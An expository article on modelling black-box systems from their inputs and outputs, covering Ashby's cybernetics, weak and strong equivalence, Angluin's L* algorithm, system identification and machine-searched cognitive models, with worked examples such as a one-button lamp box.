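# Inferring a hidden procedure from observed behaviour: what models of black-box systems can and cannot show

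## What is a black box, and what does it mean to model one?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inside they cannot examine. The term comes from electrical engineering. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes the original problem, in which an engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage or shock, and output terminals, where he can watch what happens. He then has to deduce what he can about the contents. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, extended the problem to brains, animals and people.

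A common way to deal with a black box is to write down a procedure, a sequence of steps that would turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the box. A researcher who offers such a procedure as a hypothesis about the box has made a behavioural model of it. The model may predict the box's outputs very well, but people who call it "right" can mean different things, some much harder to establish than others.

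### Inputs, outputs and behaviour

The basic vocabulary is older than Ashby's book. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that modifies it in any manner. They contrasted "behavioristic" study with "functional" study. The first examines an object's output and how it relates to the input, deliberately leaving out the object's structure, while the second is mainly concerned with internal organisation. They defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, but admitted that this was too wide to be useful without further classification. For work on black boxes, it is more useful to define a system's behaviour as the outputs it gives to inputs, including their order over time.

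The experimenter has to choose which variables count as inputs and which as outputs. Ashby pointed out that every real system has indefinitely many of both, since an experimenter could prod it, heat it or shine a light on it, and could photograph it or take its temperature. In an orderly investigation, the experimenter fixes the two sets beforehand, at least provisionally, and then records the inputs and outputs in time order. Ashby called this record a protocol. If the experimenter later adds variables, Ashby treats the result as equivalent to a new box, even though the physical object is the same.

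### Who has this problem

Ashby gives an example from engineering in which the box was literally sealed. A secret bomb-sight had become defective, and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. In his example from psychology, a researcher applies various stimuli to a rat in a maze, watches what the rat does and tries to infer something about a neural mechanism that the researcher cannot observe.

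Economists can treat a person who makes decisions as a black box. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. The input is the condition of a bus, chiefly its mileage, and the output is Zurcher's decision to replace the engine or leave it in. Rust hypothesised that these decisions coincide with an optimal stopping rule, a strategy for when to keep running an engine and when to replace it. Shum explains in *Lecture notes* on the paper that the simplest form of the rule is to replace the engine once its mileage reaches a cutoff x*, which is the same in every period. But Zurcher could see things about a bus that the economist could not, so he might replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another at the same mileage. The model includes an unobserved term to account for such cases.

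The same problem arises for people who study AI systems through their outputs. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) play rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents in games of 300 rounds, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. The researchers compared these with 129,087 choices that 411 people had made against the same opponents in an earlier experiment. To describe each kind of player, they used AlphaEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate programs to raise their score. A program scored well if it predicted a player's moves accurately and its code was easy for a person to follow.

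### Black to whom?

In *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self*, von Glasersfeld (1979) discussed how children form basic concepts and described the black box as exclusively an observer's concept, not a property of the box. People call something a black box when they suspect that it performs some function but for some reason cannot dismantle it to see what is going on. Strictly speaking, there are no black boxes, although "there may be many boxes that are black for someone".

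This is true of the examples above. The bomb-sight was not a black box to its designers. The public cannot inspect Google's Gemini models, two of the four that Wang and colleagues tested, but some Google engineers can read every number inside them. Another of the four, GPT OSS 120B, is openly available, so anyone with the hardware can look inside. It was a black box in that study only because the researchers limited themselves to observing its moves.

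A system can also be a black box even if it can be opened. Von Glasersfeld gives the example of living organisms: when someone cuts one open, most of its interesting functions remain invisible or have already stopped.

He then distinguishes two attitudes an observer can take. The behaviourist (a psychologist who studies only observable stimuli and responses) and the cyberneticist both begin by looking for regularities in the sequence of inputs and outputs. The behaviourist is satisfied if he finds them, because they let him make probabilistic predictions about what the box will do. The cyberneticist also wants to know how the box could be producing them, and tries to design a mechanism that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The mechanism may be a working physical machine, but more often, for lack of time or money, it is a theoretical model, which shows at least that there is a logically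 feasible way to perform the function.

Scientists in other fields also form hypotheses about things they cannot see, but according to von Glasersfeld they expect to check them against observation eventually, while a "true cyberneticist" knows that he can never observe the intelligent functions he investigates. This claim is about intelligence and does not apply to every black box, since a mechanic can open a bomb-sight and see what is inside. Von Glasersfeld applied it to the developing child, whom a psychologist watches from outside while conjecturing how the child builds up a picture of the world. He also treated outside reality itself as a black box, which is a much broader thesis.

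### A box with one button and one lamp

A simple example of a black box is a sealed box with one button and one lamp. The lamp is on when the number of presses so far is a multiple of three, and off otherwise. Zero is a multiple of three, so the lamp is on before anyone touches the button. The lamp goes off at the first press, stays off at the second, and comes back on at the third, and then the pattern repeats.

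The same input here does not always have the same effect. One press turns the lamp off, the next changes nothing, and the one after that turns it on. The effect of a press depends on earlier presses, so the box must retain something from its past. A system's state is whatever it retains from its past that affects its later outputs.

The rule about multiples of three is the kind of regularity that would satisfy von Glasersfeld's behaviourist. It gives the lamp's state for any number of presses, but leaves open whether anything in the box counts or divides. A procedure has to specify what happens inside the box, and the following two would both fit the rule.

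The running-total procedure keeps a count of all presses so far. At each press it adds one to the count, divides the count by three, and switches the lamp on if there is no remainder and off if there is one.

The three-place procedure has places 0, 1 and 2, and begins at 0. Each press moves it to the next place, or from 2 back to 0, so it doesn't keep a total of the presses. The lamp is on at place 0 and off at the other two.

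| Presses so far | Lamp | State in the running-total procedure | State in the three-place procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | on | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | off | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | off | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | on | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | off | 7 | 1 |

Either procedure, offered as a hypothesis about the box, is a behavioural model of it. Wang and colleagues give a formal definition of the term for their game, and it has the same structure. They write a behavioural model as a function

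φ(a_t, a°_t, r_t, h_t, θ) → (p̂_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).

In round t, the function takes in the player's own move a_t, the opponent's move a°_t, the reward r_t and the current state h_t. It returns a probability for each of the player's possible next moves, p̂_{t+1}, and an updated state h_{t+1}. The researchers fit the function's adjustable numbers, θ, to the recorded games. The lamp box needs a simpler function, which takes in a press and the old state, returns the lamp's condition and the new state, and has no numbers to fit. In the three-place procedure, the new state is the old state plus 1, or 0 if that sum is 3.

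The state can be empty. In the study, AlphaEvolve started from a program that retains nothing and always gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of one third each. Game theory prescribes this strategy for a rational player. The program describes people poorly, because they do not play at random, but it is still a behavioural model.

### Same outputs, same steps, same parts

Suppose the sealed box does run the three-place procedure, using a toothed wheel that each press turns by a third of a revolution. Someone who has never looked inside proposes a model of it. This person might be claiming any of three things, each stronger than the one before.

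The weakest claim is that the model gives the same outputs as the box for the same inputs. Two systems that match in this way are called weakly equivalent. The two procedures in the table are weakly equivalent, since no series of presses, however long, would make their lamps differ.

In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, describes a machine for producing an equivalent of a black box. An engineer feeds the same random noise into the black box and several "white boxes", which are electrical networks built to a known plan. For each white box, the average product of its output and the black box's output determines how much it should contribute to the combined output, and feedback devices can set these contributions automatically. The combined white box then becomes what Wiener calls an "operational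 equivalent" of the black box, although its internal structure "may be vastly different".

A stronger claim is that the model follows the same steps as the box. Two systems are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. The philosopher David Buller supplies an exact test for the part about steps. Two procedures P1 and P2 are strongly equivalent, according to Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, if they are weakly equivalent and two further conditions hold for any system that can execute both:

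- every state S that the system passes through between input and output in executing P1 has exactly one corresponding state f(S) in P2;
- the corresponding states follow one another in the same order, so that if S1 leads to S2 under P1, then f(S1) leads to f(S2) under P2.

The two lamp procedures fail this test. Place 1 on the wheel has no single counterpart, because it would have to correspond to totals of 1, 4, 7 and so on. Nothing on the wheel corresponds to dividing by three, either.

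Buller borrows an arithmetical example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Given the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a computer outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n, or it might be calculating the same product and then adding (2n − n). The two procedures are weakly equivalent because they give the same output for every n, but they are not strongly equivalent because the second includes a doubling and a subtraction that the first does not.

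Two boxes can follow the same steps and still not be strongly equivalent, because their basic operations may differ. Suppose two boxes both keep a running total and divide it by three after every press. One divides by subtracting three until less than three is left, and the other looks up the remainder in a stored table. They match step for step when described as "add one, divide, check the remainder", but they carry out the division differently, so they are not strongly equivalent. Cognitive scientists call the set of operations that a system performs without any further procedure its architecture. According to LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures*, an algorithm is explained in terms of architectural components, and only the architecture is described in physical terms.

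The strongest claim is that the model has the same physical parts as the box. A model whose parts and steps both correspond to those of the system itself is a replica. An electronic circuit with three stable conditions could run the three-place procedure exactly as the toothed wheel does, moving on one place at a press and checking for place 0. It would be strongly equivalent to the wheel and would share no component with it. A replica of the box would need a wheel where the box has a wheel and a contact where the box has a contact. (Some writers use the word more loosely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the scale models in wind tunnels as replicas, on the strength of a likeness in observable properties, and contrasts them with analogue models, which obey the same laws as their subject but are physically quite different from it.)

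Rosenblueth and colleagues drew the same contrast in 1943. An engineer of their day building a robot to behave roughly like an animal would have used metal parts, some dielectrics and many vacuum tubes rather than proteins. They thought later engineers might copy an animal's structure as well as its behaviour, and they described the limit of that effort: "The ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat".

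Published models do not always keep to one of these claims. Rust's hypothesis was about outputs. He proposed that Zurcher's decisions coincide with those of the rule, which could be true even if Zurcher never calculated anything. Wang and colleagues warn that their programs "may not correspond to actual causal mechanisms of behavior", yet they conclude from those programs that the strongest language models maintain more sophisticated models of their opponents than people do, which sounds like a claim about steps. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) defines an agent's "behavioural intention" as a decision rule that maps the history of play to the next action, a definition that concerns only outputs. But the paper also holds that the behaviour reflects no genuine intentions or internal goals, which denies that the agent has them rather than leaving the question open.

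## How is a hypothetical procedure worked out from inputs and outputs?

Every method of modelling a black box starts from a record of its inputs and outputs. The methods differ in who chooses the inputs and how much the modeller adds to the record; Ashby, for example, tried to add nothing.

### Reading a table off the record

Ashby's worked example is a box with two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. An experimenter notes the input and the output together at 17 successive times:

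| Times | Inputs, in order | Outputs, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | α α α α α β | g j f f f f |
| 7 to 12 | β β α α β α | h h h j f h |
| 13 to 17 | β β α β α | j f h j f |

The experimenter can choose the inputs in any way. Ashby argues that someone who knows nothing about a box has no reason to prefer one method to another, so throwing a die is as defensible as any other.

Seventeen observations contain 16 transitions. At time 1 the input is α and the output is g, and at time 2 the output is j, so under α, g led to j. The experimenter goes through the whole record like this and puts each transition in the cell for its input and its starting output:

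| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | (never observed) | h, h | f, f |

The experimenter next checks that no cell contains two different letters. If none does, the transitions are what Ashby calls single-valued. All seven filled cells pass this check, so the experimenter can write each letter once. The table is then a procedure for finding the next output, which is the letter in the row for the present input and the column for the present output.

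The eighth cell stays empty. The output g occurs only at time 1, when the input was α, so the record contains nothing about what β would have done. The experimenter cannot go back and try it either, because none of the filled cells contains a g, which means that no observed transition leads there. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible, and his most dramatic example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the examination. The experimenter can leave g out of the study or look for a further input that leads back to it. (In the next section of his book Ashby prints the table with an f in the empty cell. This looks like a slip, since nothing in the protocol supports it.)

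Ashby concluded that once the inputs and outputs are fixed, everything an experimenter can learn about a box comes from "re-coding the protocol; all that, and nothing more". The table only rearranges the record in a shorter form. To use it for prediction, the experimenter must add an assumption that is not in the record, namely that the box will carry on as before.

### When one output has two successors

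The box with one button and one lamp fails Ashby's check. With one press at each step, the lamp is on, off, off, on, off, off, on. It always goes off after being on, but after being off it sometimes stays off and sometimes comes on.

Ashby offers two remedies for a record like this. The first is to include more variables and see whether the enlarged system is single-valued. A chemist may find that a reaction behaves unpredictably until he allows for traces of chloride, and Ashby thinks a great deal of research consists of such searches. Someone with the lamp box might put an ear to the case and hear that the wheel clicks more loudly at one of its places. The second remedy is to give up on predicting each step and look for regularity in the averages. In a long record of the lamp box, "off" leads to "on" half the time, which is true but leaves out a pattern that has no exceptions.

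The observer can also sort the transitions by the last two lamp conditions instead of the last one. "On, off" always leads to off, "off, off" always leads to on, and "off, on" always leads to off. The record is now single-valued, but this is still only re-coding, because the observer saw everything in the new table.

This method will not work for every box. Suppose the lamp box has a second button that does nothing, and someone presses it fifty times while the lamp is off. The last fifty entries in the protocol are the same whether the wheel is at place 1 or place 2, but the next press of the working button will turn the lamp on from only one of those places. However many recent entries the experimenter uses, the method will fail after a longer run of idle presses. To get a compact rule, he has to assume that the box has several hidden states and stays in the same one while he presses the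 idle button.

That supposition goes beyond re-coding, because the protocol contains presses and lamp conditions but no states. An experimenter who says that the box has three states is claiming that it retains something between presses, and predicting the results of experiments that nobody has done. Other sets of states would account for the record equally well, as the next section discusses.

### Angluin's method for finding the states

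A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, has a fixed, finite number of states, and each input leads from one state to a definite next one. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore posed the problem of learning such a machine from experiments and proved that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the machine. For example, until someone enters the whole code, a lock with a six-digit code behaves exactly like a box that never opens, so it may take a million attempts to tell the two apart. Working from an existing record of inputs and outputs is no easier in general, because finding the smallest machine that fits the record is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in every case.

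Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, made the problem tractable by allowing the learner two kinds of question. (Her algorithm is known as L*.)

- In a **membership query**, the learner resets the box, applies a chosen series of inputs and notes the output. The name comes from the theory of formal languages, where the question is whether a string belongs to a certain set. For the lamp box, the set contains every series of presses that leaves the lamp on.
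- In an **equivalence query**, the learner proposes a complete machine. A teacher who knows the box either confirms that the machine is correct or supplies a counterexample, a series of inputs for which the machine and the box give different outputs.

With these two kinds of query, Angluin showed, a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly.

The learner keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a series of inputs that brings the box into some condition, and each column is a test to carry out from there. The lecture notes *DFA learning* call the input series access words and the tests test words. For the lamp box, the learner begins with one row, "no presses", and one column, "look at the lamp now", and records that the lamp is on.

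The learner then tries one press beyond each row. A table is closed, as the lecture notes *Learning a DFA* define it, if every row reached in this way matches a row that the learner has already accepted. After one press the lamp is off, which matches nothing so far, so the learner accepts "one press" as a second row and tries two presses. The lamp is off again. This matches the row for one press, so the table is closed:

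| Presses | Lamp now |
|---|---|
| 0 (accepted) | on |
| 1 (accepted) | off |
| 2 (one press beyond) | off |

A closed table can be turned into a machine with one state for each distinct accepted row. The row for no presses becomes the starting state, with the lamp on. One press leads to the second state, with the lamp off. Another press leads to the row for two presses, which is the same as the row for one press, so the machine stays in the second state. According to this model, the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off.

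The model fits every test made so far, but it is wrong. The learner submits it in an equivalence query, and the teacher replies with a counterexample of three presses, after which the real lamp is on but the model predicts that it is off.

The learner now accepts the rows for two and three presses as well, and tries four. At this point another requirement comes in. A table is consistent if any two accepted rows that look alike still look alike after one further input. The rows for one press and two presses both read "off". But one more press takes the first to "off" and the second to "on", so they cannot be the same state. The learner adds the test that separated them, "one more press", as a new column:

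| Presses | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |
| 4 (one press beyond) | off | off |

The table now has three different rows. The row for three presses is the same as the row for none, so the third press leads back to the start. This gives the three-place procedure, which the teacher accepts. The whole run used six series of presses, from none to five, and two equivalence queries.

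On larger machines, the learner repeats the cycle. The textbook *Grammatical Inference* (2010) describes how the learner proposes the machine that the table represents, uses the counterexample to update the table, and fills the gaps with membership queries, until the teacher has no counterexample left. The lecture slides *Learning with queries* work through a machine with two inputs, a and b. In that example, adding the test "b" to the table takes seven more membership queries. The table then has four different rows, which give a machine with four states.

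L* adds a new state only when a test distinguishes two input sequences that had looked alike. This lets it infer hidden states from a record of inputs and outputs without guessing, but it also means that the result is always the machine with the fewest states that produces the observed behaviour. If the lamp box had contained a running total instead of a wheel, L* would have returned the same three states.

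### What the queries cost

The algorithm needs fairly few membership queries. In most versions, their number grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the square of the number of states. But each query starts from a reset, so the method applies only to boxes that the learner can return to their starting state. Researchers who learned models of Dutch, German, Swedish and British bank cards needed between 855 and 1,696 queries per card, including the tests to check the models, which had four to eight states.

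Equivalence queries are the hardest to answer, because nobody who needs to learn a box has a teacher who already knows it. In practice, the learner runs many tests on both the proposed machine and the box and looks for a disagreement. For the lamp box, one extra press would have been enough. In general, if there are k inputs, the proposed machine has n states and the box has n′, the learner may in the worst case need tests that contain every sequence of n′ − n inputs, and there are k^(n′−n) of these. With ten inputs, that is 1,000 sequences if the proposed machine is missing three states and a million if it is missing six.

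The learner doesn't know how many states the box has, so a model that has passed every test may still be wrong, unless there is independent reason to believe that the box has no more than a certain number of states. For example, suppose a model predicts that the lamp will be lit at first and then dark for ever. If the real lamp goes dark but lights again on the thousandth press, the model will match the box for the first 999 presses.

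### Learned machines and security flaws

Computer scientists have used methods like this to find faults in commercial products. One group built a Lego robot to press the buttons on a card reader that a bank's customers use to log in. The state machine they inferred for one version of the reader had four states and revealed a security flaw. The state machine for a newer version, which no longer had the flaw, had three states.

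De Ruiter and Poll used the technique on TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. They tested nine implementations and found new security flaws in three. Their model of Java 1.8.0.25 contained two ways for the client and server to start exchanging data, the one in the TLS standard and another that should not have existed. An attacker could use the second to set up a connection that both programs treated as secure, while anyone on the line could read and alter what the client sent. The developers fixed the flaw in a critical security update, and De Ruiter and Poll learned a model of a later release, 1.8.0.31, to confirm that it was gone.

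The learned machines had only 6 to 16 states, far fewer than the programs have. They were so small because the researchers had built a translator that turned a short list of abstract inputs into real network messages and the replies into a short list of outputs. Someone with a different translator would have learned a different machine from the same program, which is Ashby's point that choosing new variables amounts to choosing a new box.

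The researchers needed only weak equivalence for this purpose, because a forbidden sequence of messages is a fact about inputs and outputs. The Java code didn't have to be organised in anything like the states of the learned machine. They could confirm the flaw by carrying out the attack.

### Systems that vary continuously

When the inputs and outputs are continuous quantities such as voltage or speed, engineers use a family of methods called system identification. It has four stages: choosing a class of models, varying the input, fitting the model, and checking it on fresh data.

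Ashby describes a mechanical system that makes a good example. A shaft turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and a trough of liquid slows the wheel down. With w for the input and z for the output, the system obeys an equation of the form

a z″ + b z′ + c z = w,

where z′ is the rate at which z changes and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. An engineer who suspects that a box contains something of this kind chooses the class of all such equations. The unknowns are the three numbers a, b and c.

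To find a, b and c in the equation az″ + bz′ + cz = w, the engineer has to vary the input w enough. If the engineer holds w constant and waits for the wheel to come to rest, z′ and z″ are both zero and the equation becomes cz = w, which gives c but not a or b. A steady sine wave of frequency ω gives b, but a and c affect the output only through the combination c − aω², so many pairs of values for a and c would fit equally well. Testing a second frequency separates a from c. Random noise, which Wiener fed into his black and white boxes, contains a wide range of frequencies at once.

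The engineer usually fits the model by choosing the values of a, b and c that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded outputs. He then tests the fitted equation on data he did not use for fitting, because a model with many adjustable numbers can closely match the accidental fluctuations in one recording and then do badly on the next.

The engineer chooses the class of models. A fitting routine will return values for a, b and c even if the box contains nothing like a wheel on a spring, but checking the fitted model against fresh data may expose the mistaken choice.

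### Small networks fitted to choices

People and animals are harder to study than card readers. L* needs to reset the system being studied, but Ashby noted that no simple manipulation can return an organism to its "unsophisticated" starting state once it has learned something. A psychologist studying the species can at least use a new individual. Animals also make different choices in what look like the same circumstances. Researchers studying how people and animals learn from rewards therefore work much as engineers do in system identification, using models that give a probability for each possible choice.

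Traditionally they write these models by hand. In a typical one, the subject keeps a value V for each option and updates it after each reward r by the rule

new V = old V + η(r − old V),

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The subject then tends to choose the option with the higher value. Models of this kind belong to reinforcement learning. In a rival family, the Bayesian models, the subject works out how probable it is that each option is currently the better one. Either way, a researcher can fit only the models that somebody has thought of.

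Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, replaced the handwritten rule with a recurrent neural network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next and so has a state. Such networks usually have many units and are hard to interpret, but theirs often had only one to four units, each holding a single number. A network took in the subject's last action, its result and the reward, updated its units and gave a probability for each possible next action. The researchers fitted these networks to individual subjects in eight datasets from six tasks. In one task, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between options rewarded with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which swapped without warning.

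For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 handmade models. They divided each dataset into ten parts, predicted each part with models fitted on the other nine, and scored each model by how much probability it gave to the animal's actual choices. A network scored best on every animal dataset. Two units were enough for the monkeys and for four rats in another task, while four units did best for 17 mice in a more complicated one. A network with a given number of units also beat every handmade model with the same number of internal variables.

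This comparison is equal in only one respect. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable numbers, while the handmade models have between two and ten. Testing on held-out choices guards against overfitting, but the extra flexibility requires more data. The networks overtook the handmade models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, which people in experiments rarely complete. For three human tasks, with 918 to 1,961 participants each, the researchers trained a large network on all participants together, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large one. Networks with five to 20 units fit the human data best. The researchers describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

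They also tested the method on simulated subjects that followed known reinforcement-learning or Bayesian rules, fitting networks to the subjects' choices. The best network predicted those choices as well as the true rule did, and had the same number of internal variables. So the number of units at which prediction stops improving gives some indication of how many things a subject keeps track of. It is a looser guide than the number of states in L*, because it depends on the type of network and the amount of data.

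To turn a fitted network into a stated procedure, Ji-An and colleagues plotted how each outcome changed the network's preferences. In the handmade model they used for comparison, only the value of the option the monkey has just chosen changes. In the two-unit network for one of the monkeys, the value of an option that had gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in a conventional model of forgetting it would drift towards zero. They added this drift to the handmade model as a rule. The new model predicted better than versions with ordinary forgetting, and almost as well as the network.

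### Searching for programs directly

Someone still has to interpret even a small network. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched instead for the procedure in the form of a short computer program. They adapted FunSearch, which uses the better programs from each round as starting points for the next, much like AlphaEvolve, the tool Wang and colleagues used on rock-paper-scissors. Their data came from humans, rats and fruit flies performing a classic reward-learning task. For each species, the search produced programs that predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive model. In *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), an online thread about the work, Castro said the team had picked the final programs mostly for accuracy.

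Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) gave simplicity more weight in a larger follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They used AlphaEvolve itself to search first for the best-fitting program, however complicated, and then for simpler programs that stayed above a set level of fit. They ran each search on half of the subjects in a dataset and kept the other half for testing. They scored programs by normalised likelihood, which is roughly the average probability that a program gave to the subject's choice. The table shows how many percentage points the best-fitting programs were ahead of the best handmade model and of a recurrent network.

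| Dataset | Lead over handmade model | Lead over recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, simple choice task | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Fruit flies | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

On average across the datasets, the programs did about as well as the networks. According to Kasenberg and colleagues, earlier searches with language models, including the one by Castro and colleagues, had not produced programs that matched the networks. The programs' lead over the handmade models was large only for humans. When the researchers ran the programs as simulated subjects, past rewards and choices influenced the simulated choices in much the same way as they influenced the real ones. This was less true of the handmade models.

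The best-fitting programs are so complicated that they explain little. By one measure of the effort a programmer would need to understand them, they took on average nearly 13 times as much as the handmade models. The simplest programs from the second search took only 59% as much effort as the handmade models, and 54 of the 58 programs that the researchers compared with those models still predicted significantly better. Kasenberg and colleagues could easily understand the simplest programs, but often could not fully understand those that stayed closest to the best fit.

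One of the programs' rules led to a new prediction about people. In the human task, each participant chose repeatedly among four keys and won between 1 and 100 points each time. The programs appeared to update the value of the chosen key gradually, as in the traditional rule, but automatic tests showed that replacing the old value with the latest reward (the traditional rule with η set to 1) worked as well. The values of the other three keys moved gradually towards a recent average of the rewards. If people updated values this way, a high reward on the last trial would make them more likely to repeat their choice, while high rewards on earlier trials would make them more likely to switch, because those rewards had raised the values of the other keys and no longer counted towards the chosen one. The traditional rule predicts that high rewards on earlier trials would also make people more likely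 to repeat their choice.

Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern by re-analysing existing human data, and they found it. This is weaker evidence than a new experiment would have provided. The pattern is in people's choices, so it counts against the traditional rule but does not show that people overwrite anything in their heads.

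## Why do many different procedures fit the same behaviour?

More than one procedure would produce the pattern that Kasenberg and colleagues found in people's choices. This is called underdetermination: the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. Two procedures can give the same outputs for every possible input, so that no test of the outputs can distinguish them. They can also differ only after the point where the finite record ends. Sometimes the record contains enough information to tell the procedures apart, but working out the answer would take an impractically long time.

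### Different parts, same equation

Ashby's heavy wheel on a spring, which obeys the equation az″ + bz′ + cz = w, has an electrical twin. In the twin, a variable voltage drives a coil of inductance L, a resistor R and a capacitor C, connected one after another, and a meter adds up all the current that has passed. If w is the voltage and z is the meter reading, the circuit obeys

L z″ + R z′ + z/C = w.

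This is the wheel's equation with a = L, b = R and c = 1/C. The coil corresponds to the heavy wheel, the resistor to the liquid that slows it down, and the capacitor to the spring. If these values match and both systems start from rest, any series of inputs will produce the same series of outputs from both. Ashby writes that when the parts between input and output are covered, the two systems are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests".

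Ashby means tests that use the chosen input and output. Someone who tilted the two machines might hear liquid in one of them, but that would add a variable, and he treats a box with an added variable as a new box. His example is a radio set, which has one diagram of connections for an electrician and another for a mechanic. An insulator holds two parts firmly together but lets no current pass between them, so an investigator who pushes on the parts will find a connection, but one who applies a voltage will not.

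Ashby calls such systems isomorphic, which means roughly that they have the same pattern. For machines with separate states he gives an exact definition. Two machines are isomorphic if someone can rename the states and inputs of one, one for one, and get the transition table of the other. His example is a pair of machines, M and N, that look unrelated:

| Machine | Input | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
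| M | α | a→a, b→c, c→d, d→c |
| M | β | a→b, b→a, c→d, d→c |
| N | δ | g→k, h→j, j→h, k→g |
| N | ε | g→k, h→h, j→g, k→g |

N becomes M when we rename δ as β, ε as α, and the states g, h, j and k as c, a, b and d. For instance, N goes from h to j under δ. After the renaming, it goes from a to b under β, which is an entry in M's table. Ashby concluded that studying a black box can identify the mechanism only "up to an isomorphism".

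The wiring is even less certain than the table. Ashby reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many different networks of relays (switches operated by an electric current) can produce any given behaviour. Suppose that current should flow from p to q only when relays X and Y are both on. An engineer can put a contact that X closes and a contact that Y closes one after the other. He can also add a second path around the Y contact, through a contact that is closed only while X is off. No current will ever get from p to q by that path, because the first X contact is open whenever the added contact is closed. The engineer can add any number of useless contacts without changing what the network does.

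### Three insides for the lamp box

Instead of the three-place wheel or the stored count, the box with one button and one lamp might contain a six-place wheel. Each press would turn the wheel by one place, and contacts would light the lamp at places 0 and 3.

| Presses | Lamp | Three-place wheel | Six-place wheel | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
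| 2 | off | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | on | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | off | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | off | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | on | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The lamp column is the same for all three, however far the table continues. Automata theory has an exact account of what such a column does establish. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use it in an argument about whether a simulated brain could be conscious. They treat two states x and y as equivalent if

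o(δ*(x, w)) = o(δ*(y, w)) for every series of inputs w,

where δ*(x, w) is the state that the system reaches from x after the inputs w, and o is the output in that state. In other words, x and y are equivalent if nothing that anyone does to the box afterwards will show which of them it was in.

On the six-place wheel, places 0 and 3 are equivalent. The lamp is on at both, and after any number of further presses it will be in the same condition from either starting place. The same is true of places 1 and 4, and of places 2 and 5, so merging each pair leaves three states. The stored count also reduces to three states, because totals that differ by a multiple of three, such as 0, 3, 6 and 9, merge into one.

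Merging all the equivalent states produces the minimal machine, which is unique except for the names of its states. Each state stands for a different set of future responses, and the behaviour alone determines those sets. Kanai and Ma state as a theorem that if two systems have the same complete input-output behaviour, their reduced machines are isomorphic.

Angluin's algorithm, L*, finds this minimal machine, but a real box need not be minimal. A manufacturer with a stock of six-place wheels might well use one. While the box works properly, its outputs don't show which wheel it has, but the difference would matter if a contact wore out. If the six-place wheel lost its contact at place 3, the lamp would come on at every sixth press, whereas if the three-place wheel lost its only contact, the lamp would never come on again.

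### Two separate stores or a coupled pair

The six-place wheel and the stored count both have more states than they need. If an observer knew that the lamp box had no spare states, the only uncertainty left about its states would be their names. For a box with continuous quantities, the same knowledge would leave much more uncertainty.

Suppose a system has two separate stores, A and B, which both start at 1. At each step, A keeps 0.5 of its contents and B keeps 0.2. The output is the total of the two, so it begins 2, 0.7, 0.29.

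Another system has two quantities, p and q, which start at 2 and 0.7. Its output is p alone, and at each step

new p = q
new q = −0.1p + 0.7q.

In matrix form, the state (p, q) starts at (2, 0.7) and is multiplied at each step by [[0, 1], [−0.1, 0.7]].

| Step | A | B | Output A + B | p (output) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
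| 3 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.0641 |

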